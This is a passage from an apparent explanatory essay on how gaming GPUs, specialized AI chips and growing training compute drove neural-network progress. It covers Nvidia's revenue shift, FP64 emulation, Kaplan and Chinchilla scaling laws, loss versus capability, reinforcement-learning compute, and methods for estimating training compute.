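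Speed-ups of this size depend heavily on how well the CPU program is written. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Victor Lee and colleagues at Intel tested the same gaming card on 14 other tasks. After they tuned the programs for both chips, the GPU was on average only 2.5 times as fast as a quad-core CPU. Intel sold CPUs, so it had an interest in that result. But Raina and colleagues' 72-fold gain is several times the ratio of their two chips' peak speeds, so their CPU must have run well below its peak.

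In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained plain neural networks with backpropagation, a method that had become popular in the 1980s. A GTX 280 graphics card sped up the main calculations about 40-fold. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 0.35% of the digits in a standard test, a record low at the time. They credited this result to large networks, many artificially distorted training images and graphics cards.

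In 2011 the group used GPUs to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Training was 10 to 60 times as fast as on a CPU. That year their networks won a contest in recognizing German traffic signs, with an error rate of 0.54%, compared with an average of 1.16% for people.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto produced the result that persuaded most researchers. In the ImageNet contest, a program had to choose which of 1,000 categories described the object in a photograph, and it failed if the right category was not among its five best guesses. Their entry, now known as AlexNet, failed on 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

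AlexNet had 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. The network was too large to train in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers put half of it on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Training used at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total if both cards had run at full speed throughout. An H100 at 40% of its peak could do that much computation in about an hour. A single network had an error of 18.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images, and had an error of 15.3%.

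More data and a change in network design contributed alongside faster chips. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labeled photographs, far more than earlier collections. The researchers used a simpler function after each sum, which let a small test network reach a given training error in a sixth of the time. But they wrote that they could improve the results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

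Without GPUs, the same experiments would probably have come years later. At the growth rate Owens and colleagues give, CPUs take about three years to become 2.5 times as fast and about 11 years to become 40 times as fast. A rich company could avoid the wait by using many CPUs at once. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 cores. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* reported training a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs. GPUs thus let a university group attempt work that had required a company's data center.

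### How games paid for the chips

Chip makers spend a great deal on design before they sell the first chip. If a design cost $500 million (an illustrative figure), ten million game players could cover it by paying $50 each, while five thousand neural-network researchers would have had to pay $100,000 each. The games market was easily large enough. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for games, before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

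Nvidia's accounts support this explanation. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2016, more than three years after AlexNet, its data-center products brought in $339 million from all uses, including simulation, while gaming brought in $2.8 billion. Operating expenses, which include the cost of designing chips, were $2.06 billion, so AI buyers could not have funded the development of the chips they were using, or of CUDA.

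### Chips designed for neural networks

Once neural networks had become useful in products, it made sense to design chips for them. Google began its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) project in 2013, after estimating that its data centers might have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The chip was running in those data centers by 2015.

The first TPU had a grid of 256 × 256 units. Each unit could multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a sum 700 million times a second. Counting multiplications and additions separately, the chip could do about 92 trillion operations a second. Numbers passed directly from one unit to the next, so the chip could use each one many times without fetching it from memory again. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that the TPU ran the company's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as a CPU or GPU of its time,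 though the GPU they tested, Nvidia's K80, was two generations old by then. The first TPU could only run networks that other machines had trained, but later versions could also train them.

Nvidia followed in 2017 with its own matrix units, called tensor cores. These units need a fast supply of numbers, so chip makers placed stacks of memory chips beside the processor and connected them with thousands of short wires. The gaming card that Raina and colleagues used could read about 100 gigabytes a second from its memory, while AMD's MI430X, due in 2027, should reach 23,300.

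Large models also need fast links between chips. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it would fill 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each before training began. AlexNet's two cards shared data through ordinary expansion slots at no more than about 16 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's latest link carries 3,600 gigabytes a second for each GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026).

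### The shift in Nvidia's revenue

The table uses Nvidia's own figures, in billions of dollars. The 2016 and 2017 figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*, the 2025 and 2026 figures from the annual results in Nvidia (2026), and the figures for the years in between from its annual reports.

| Year to January | Gaming | Data centers | Total | Data centers' share |
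|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 7% |
| 2017 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 12% |
| 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 40% |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 56% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 130.5 | 88% |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 215.9 | 90% |

Over the ten years, gaming revenue grew almost sixfold and data-center revenue grew about 570-fold. Fiscal 2023 was the first full year in which data-center revenue exceeded gaming revenue, partly because gaming sales fell 27%. Data centers' share of total revenue also passed half that year, which was nearly over when ChatGPT came out, but more than 90% of the dollar growth in data-center revenue came after fiscal 2023.

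Nvidia reported in November that data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At that rate, the company earns as much from data centers in seven hours as it did in all of fiscal 2016. All its other products, including gaming cards, brought in $8.2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

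These figures are only a rough measure of spending on AI. Data-center revenue includes networking equipment and chips for simulation, and gaming revenue includes some cards bought to run AI models or, in earlier years, to mine cryptocurrency. But these errors are too small to change the conclusion.

### Weaker arithmetic for simulation

Nvidia has devoted more of the area on its data-center chips to low-precision arithmetic and less to the 64-bit arithmetic that many simulations need. Tom's Hardware's *AMD attacks Nvidia's FP64 emulation at SC26* (2026) calls this sensible business, since demand from AI has grown rapidly while demand for 64-bit supercomputing has stayed flat. The speeds below, in trillion FLOP/s, come from Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026).

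| Chip | 64-bit, ordinary units | 64-bit, matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 67 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 37 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 200 (emulated) |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | Not listed separately |

The B300 runs ordinary 64-bit work at less than a twenty-fifth of the H100's speed. Rubin is much faster than the B300 at this work but still slightly slower than the H100, which is four years older.

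The figure of 200 for Rubin comes from emulation, in which the chip builds a high-precision result out of low-precision ones. People do the same when they multiply long numbers by hand. A machine that can multiply only two-digit numbers can still find 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting each into two parts:

12×56×10,000 + (12×78 + 34×56)×100 + 34×78 = 7,006,652

Splitting each of two numbers into two pieces replaces one large multiplication with four small ones. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, so splitting it into pieces of seven digits gives eight pieces, and each multiplication then needs up to 64 small products. This is worthwhile only if the low-precision units are much more than 64 times as fast as the 64-bit ones, or if another method needs fewer products.

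Nvidia's newest software uses such a method, called Ozaki-II. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах*, emulated matrix multiplication on one workstation-class card ran 10 times as fast as on the card's own 64-bit units for small matrices and 23 times as fast for the largest. The gains are this large partly because that card's 64-bit units are slow.

Nvidia and AMD disagree about how widely emulation can replace real 64-bit units. ServerNews' *FP64 у вас ненастоящий* quotes Nvidia's Dan Ernst as saying that emulation is at least as accurate as the hardware. AMD's Nicholas Malaya replies that it works well on problems where a small change in the input changes the answer only slightly, but can fail on others, such as simulations of combustion. He also says it departs from the standard rules for special values such as infinity. AMD estimates that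 emulation can need up to three times as much memory, and that fewer than 10% of scientific programs do the large, dense matrix multiplications it speeds up.

AMD sells the alternative, so its 10% figure should be treated with some caution. AMD's general point is sound, because emulation on matrix units can't help a program that does little matrix multiplication. The TOP500 test, by contrast, suits emulation almost perfectly, so a high score from a machine that uses emulation would be a poor guide to its performance on most simulations.

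Supercomputing centers have chosen different chips. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the French project Alice Recoque picked AMD's MI430X, according to Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026). Centers in Germany and California will use Rubin, which Nvidia (2026) promotes for combining simulation and AI. Nvidia has also announced Rubin HPC, a separate chip for scientific work due in 2028, but has not given its 64-bit speed.

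AI gives governments a reason to keep paying for accurate simulations, because some AI models have no other reliable source of training data. Darío Gil, a senior US energy official, said in an interview reported by ServerNews in February 2026 that laboratories use examples from 64-bit simulations to train AI models that are often 10 to 100 times as fast as the simulations.

### Fewer bargains for gamers

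The standard GTX 580, with 1.5 gigabytes of memory, cost $499 in 2010. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, launched at $1,999, more than two and a half times as much after inflation. It also has a larger chip and about 21 times as much memory, so AI demand explains only part of the increase. The worst shortage of gaming cards, in 2021, came before ChatGPT and had more to do with the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining than with AI.

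The pressure from AI is now clearer in the memory supply. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase was mainly for memory under multiyear contracts. Gaming cards use a different type of memory from AI chips, but the same few companies make both types and can shift factory space to whichever pays more.

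Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 41% to a record in fiscal 2026, so AI has not simply displaced its gaming business. The increase could reflect more cards sold, higher prices, or both. Players have also benefited from tensor cores, which were designed for AI and run the neural networks that enlarge images and generate frames in games.

### The hardware lottery

Neural networks may owe their success partly to luck. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker warns that specialized chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that don't suit them.

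Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but most researchers preferred other methods until cheap parallel chips arrived. Those chips existed because people wanted better-looking games. If the games industry had settled on a different kind of chip, neural networks might have stayed out of favor for years longer.

Evidence also suggests that chip design now holds back some ideas. A network in which nine of every ten weights are zero should need a tenth of the arithmetic, but tensor cores gain at most a factor of two from skipping zeros. A researcher who tests such a network on a GPU will find the results disappointing, even if it would work well on a chip designed for it.

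*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the warning to Transformers, the network design behind today's language models. It suggests that chips tuned for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps. This is a poor example because most text diffusion models are Transformers and run well on the same chips.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can also shape the hardware. It advises them to write algorithms for chips that are not yet common, which helps create a market for those chips. The TPU and tensor cores show that research can influence hardware, since companies designed both for neural networks. But neural networks had already proved successful on chips that somebody else had paid for, so these examples offer little encouragement to a researcher whose idea runs badly on every existing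 chip.

Running well on GPUs has not been enough for a method to succeed. Raina and colleagues used GPUs to speed up deep belief networks and sparse coding, two methods that learn from unlabeled data. Both ran well on gaming cards, but within a few years most researchers had dropped them for networks like AlexNet. GPUs made a family of methods practical, and researchers then chose among them by their results on tests such as ImageNet.

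Neural networks suit cheap chips partly because of physical limits on chip design. After about 2005, heat prevented designers from making single processors much faster, and moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Methods that do many independent calculations and reuse each number often, as neural networks do, would therefore have run best on any cheap, fast chip. Luck probably affected when neural networks succeeded more than whether they did, though nobody can test this.

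## How more training compute produces better models

Cheap parallel chips let researchers train larger neural networks on more data. Researchers have measured how much this helps language models by keeping the network's design the same and changing only its size, its data or the length of training. These experiments are better evidence that more computing power causes improvement than the historical trends in chess or oil exploration, where the programs and the computers changed together.

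### Training by prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first long stage, a program takes text that people have already written and repeats four steps:

1. The model processes a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The program finds the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and records an error of −ln p.
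3. Backpropagation calculates, for each of the model's parameters, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the error.
4. The program moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.

The parameters are the network's weights and a few other adjustable numbers. If the model gave the right token a probability of 100%, the error is 0. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. The average error over many tokens is called the loss, and researchers usually measure it on text kept out of training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

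In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) typically made 250,000 adjustments in a training run, averaging the error over about half a million tokens before each one.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Step 1 takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or two operations per parameter for every token.

Step 3 works backward through the network and needs two results at each layer. One is how the error depends on the layer's weights. The other is how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the program needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each result takes another multiplication and addition per weight, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter. With N parameters and D training tokens,

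training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total was about 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take 25 years to do this, and 1,000 of them would take nine days.

The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in its passage. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this adds between 1% and 2% for GPT-3, but the share grows with the length of the passage. Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, so for those models N should count only the parameters that a token uses.

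### What ten times as much compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, a design that needs much less compute than its predecessors, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided the compute well between model size and training data, the loss followed a power law, proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The network's shape hardly mattered, since a 40-fold change in the ratio of its width to its depth changed the loss by only a few percent.

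A pure power law can't hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss to almost zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from having only N parameters.
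- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from training on only D tokens.

Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, α and β to the results of many small training runs. For C4, a large collection of web text, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives values equivalent to E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353.

With a fixed budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Making the model 1% larger cuts the size term by about α percent, and the loss of 1% of the tokens raises the data term by about β percent. The best choice is the point where the two effects cancel:

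α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If α and β are equal, N and D should each grow as the square root of compute. With ten times as much compute, the model and the dataset should then each be 3.2 times as large. The table applies the C4 constants to GPT-3's budget and to larger ones.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Best amount of data | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 × 10²³ (as for GPT-3) | 52 billion parameters | 1.0 trillion tokens | 0.174 | 2.043 |
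| 3.15 × 10²⁴ | 164 billion | 3.2 trillion | 0.116 | 1.985 |
| 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 517 billion | 10.1 trillion | 0.077 | 1.946 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes a third of the removable error, but only 2% to 3% of the total error. Halving the removable error takes about 51 times as much compute.

The best ratio in this fit is about 20 tokens per parameter at every compute budget. It is constant because the C4 fit assumed that α equals β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio is in general proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it changes as budgets grow if the exponents differ.

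Developers often train a smaller model for longer than this. By the same formula, a model half the best size needs 2.5 times as many tokens, and 25% more compute, to reach the same loss. It then needs half as much compute to produce each answer, so if many people use the model, the compute saved soon exceeds the extra compute used in training.

### Why two teams gave different advice

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models. In their results, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with a thousand times more compute would use 155 times as many parameters but only 6.5 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on half a token per parameter.

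Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that, as compute increases, model size and training data should grow about equally. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also needed about a quarter as much compute to run.

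Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. It normally shrinks toward the end of a run, and the small final adjustments lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues gave every run the same long schedule and used losses from the middle of runs to represent shorter ones. Those losses were higher than short runs would have reached with schedules matched to their length.

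A difference in how parameters were counted probably mattered more. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to this choice, combined with the small size of their models. A model with eight layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and lists of 512 numbers has about 26 million parameters in that table and 25 million elsewhere. In GPT-3 the table holds less than 1% of the parameters. Because the table's share shrinks as models get larger, leaving it out makes them seem to grow faster than they do.

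The Chinchilla study also contained an error. Two of its three methods supported increasing model size and training data at roughly equal rates, but the method that fitted the formula for L gave exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data. For Gopher's compute budget, this method gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter, three times the ratio DeepMind used. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the data and found that the published formula did not fit them. A corrected fit agreed with the other two methods, which supported the study's practical advice but changed the formula's constants.

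A formula that fits existing training runs well can still predict larger ones poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the lower-compute Chinchilla runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions were noticeably off, and they got worse as the difference in compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/30,000 of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly treats the law as a local description of experiments, with slopes that can change from one range to another.

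### From lower loss to new abilities

A fall in loss of 2% or 3% can reflect a large gain in a particular skill, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a skill such as choosing the right next step in a proof. If a better model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 90%, the loss on each falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.0045. Increasing GPT-3's compute budget tenfold lowers the loss in the table by 0.058, which is enough for about a dozen improvements of that size.

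A small improvement in accuracy per step also makes a large difference on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* compared the loss of the company's models with their abilities. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. As the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability a model gives the right token rises only from about 40% to 47%.

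Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers use scaling laws to forecast the loss, but they find out only afterward what a model with that loss can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also casts doubt on whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, because nearly everything else about the models improved over the same years.

### What the loss misses

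OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree not to push loss below set limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, and published Anthropic's own figures.

The table gives some of them, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so loss can only be compared between models from the same company.

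| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pre-training and hardly changes the loss. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound."

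Kaplan also argued that developers could make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. He added that a limit would push them to use more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its measure leaves out advances made after pre-training. Judging by the table, Kaplan is right that loss alone can't rank models. Still, the recent Claude models become more capable as loss falls, though at an uneven rate.

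Pretraining loss and capability indexes have also moved at different speeds. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Capability indexes show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Benchmark scores could then rise while loss stayed flat, as happened at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

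Part of the flat stretch could be an artifact, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token can rise even when the model has improved. Measuring the error per byte of text would remove this problem.

More compute is only part of the reason loss falls. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains, and according to 机器之心 (Synced), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each.

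### What reinforcement learning and long reasoning consume

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, and a program or another model grades the attempt. Training then makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. For a model with N parameters, writing an attempt takes about 2N operations per token and learning from it takes about 6N, for a total of about 8N.

Suppose a model with 52 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and then trains on the graded attempts. This takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and produces 16 grades. Pre-training on the same number of tokens would take three quarters as much compute and measure an error at each of the 160,000 tokens. Attempts are also slow to generate because the model produces tokens one at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights from memory at each step. Developers still use this method because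 it directly rewards whole solutions, unlike next-token prediction.

The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports 2025 estimates that the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million, while the largest complete training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for the reasoning stage of o3 as for that of o1, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's index and 4.4 points higher on Epoch AI's own version. The two models have almost the same loss, so the comparison is fairly clean, though OpenAI may have changed more than the amount of compute.

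Running a finished model, called inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model writes 30 times as many tokens before it answers, the answer takes at least 30 times as much compute. Accuracy on difficult benchmarks tends to rise by a steady amount each time the length of the reasoning doubles, until accuracy approaches 100%.

### Toby Ord's case for poorer returns

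The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from these longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the Claude Sonnet of October 2024, assuming that Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one. He estimated how well the reasoning model would do if it wrote no more tokens than its predecessor, and attributed the rest of the improvement to length.

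| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH contest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord also estimated from OpenAI's published charts that a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute improved results only about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. On this view, pre-training was better value, because it improved every answer without making answers longer.

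The split rests on one pair of models and depends on how one divides credit between training and longer reasoning. Training taught the newer model to use long reasoning, so much of the gain needed both. The same difficulty arose with Fichte and colleagues' SAT solvers, where most of the gains needed both new software and new hardware. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, working from the same data, had put the training's share at about half. When developers use more pre-training compute to build larger models, those models also take more compute to run. By the scaling law, with ten times as much training compute, each token takes 3.2 times as much compute to produce.

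Another reply is that the compute needed for a tenfold increase depends on the starting point. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes 9 more units, while a tenfold increase in pre-training takes 900. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve a model less per tenfold increase and still bring far more improvement per unit of compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* similarly finds that GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as the earlier trend predicted, and that developers had found other improvements that needed less compute. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than it had used for GPT-4.5.

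Evidence since 2024 supports this reply. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as in the two years before. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the pace of improvement had about doubled just once at each company, in 2024 for OpenAI's models and in late 2025 for Anthropic's. The companies' adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning at different times would explain both accelerations. The steep fall in loss at both companies in 2026 also shows that the slump in pre-training was temporary, though Ord had suggested it might be permanent.

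Ord's point about diminishing returns still applies once reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. In 2025, the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Josh You, an analyst whose estimates The Decoder reports, expected it to catch up with the compute used for the rest of training as early as 2026. After that, it could grow only about as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year.

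## How fast training compute has grown

Developers seldom disclose how much compute they used to train their models. Outside researchers estimate most of the figures behind published growth rates, using details such as a model's size or the number of chips it trained on.

### Two ways to estimate a run

One method counts operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a formula that works for most neural networks:

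training FLOP ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × examples × epochs

A forward pass turns one example into an output, and the factor of 3 accounts for the backward pass as well. An epoch is one complete run through the training data. For language models, the formula is equivalent to 6 × N × D.

The original Transformer, from 2017, needed about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for the forward pass. Google trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. With the backward pass included, training takes about three times as much compute as the forward pass alone, so the total was 3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ × 25,000 × 300,000, or about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Amodei and Hernandez's 2018 analysis for OpenAI, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, gives a separate estimate that is about 10% higher.

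The other method multiplies chip time by peak speed and by utilization, the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, applies it to ImageGPT, an OpenAI model of 2020 that completes pictures. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is a day's work for one Nvidia V100 chip. The V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores. With 86,400 seconds in a day and a utilization of 30%, the estimate is

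2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The estimate relies on assumptions about the number format and the utilization. OpenAI did not state the number format, and Epoch AI assumed 16-bit because a large company trained the model in 2020. The V100 is only about an eighth as fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the estimate would be about eight times too high if OpenAI used that format instead. The utilization assumption is safer because large runs typically reach 30% to 50%, though utilization was only about 25% for GPT-3 and reached 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

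For some models there is enough information to use both methods. For AlexNet, counting operations gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and chip time gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷, based on two GTX 580 cards running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed. The match is closer than usual. For Google's Neural Architecture Search, which trained 12,800 small networks, OpenAI got a figure about 40% higher from chip time than from counting. This difference is still well within the factor of two or three that Amodei and Hernandez were aiming for.

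### When developers disclose little

Epoch AI gives each training compute estimate in its database a 90% confidence range. The range is a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models, 10 when an important detail is ambiguous, and about 31 when the estimate relies on plausible guesses about the chips and the training time.

GPT-4 is in the last group. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so taken literally the range runs from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. This probably overstates the uncertainty about compute, because the label describes the least certain of the compute, parameter and data entries. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At a third of that speed, 25,000 of them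 would perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the unknown model's score. This is the weakest of the methods. Reinforcement learning can raise scores a great deal with little extra compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute of a reasoning model such as o3. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

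Fitting a line through dozens of models mostly cancels random errors in the individual estimates, but not errors that all go in the same direction. If the figures for 2020 are right but every recent model used three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, growth over six years would be 6 times a year instead of 5. If recent models used a third as much as estimated, it would be 4.2 times a year. Developers disclose the least about recent models, so this kind of error is a real possibility.

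### What the trend studies found

Amodei and Hernandez, Lyzhov, and Sevilla and colleagues published the first studies of the trend between 2018 and 2022. In 2024, Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. The latest figure comes from Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026. Where a study gives only yearly growth, the table converts it into a doubling time.

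| Study | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | 15 well-known results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI's 2019 addendum | 10 older papers | 1959–2012 | About 2 years |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | The 15, plus 7 newer models | 2018–2020 | More than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 early systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
| | 72 ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
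| | 16 large-scale models | Late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Sevilla and Roldán, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months |
| | Top 10 at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 months |
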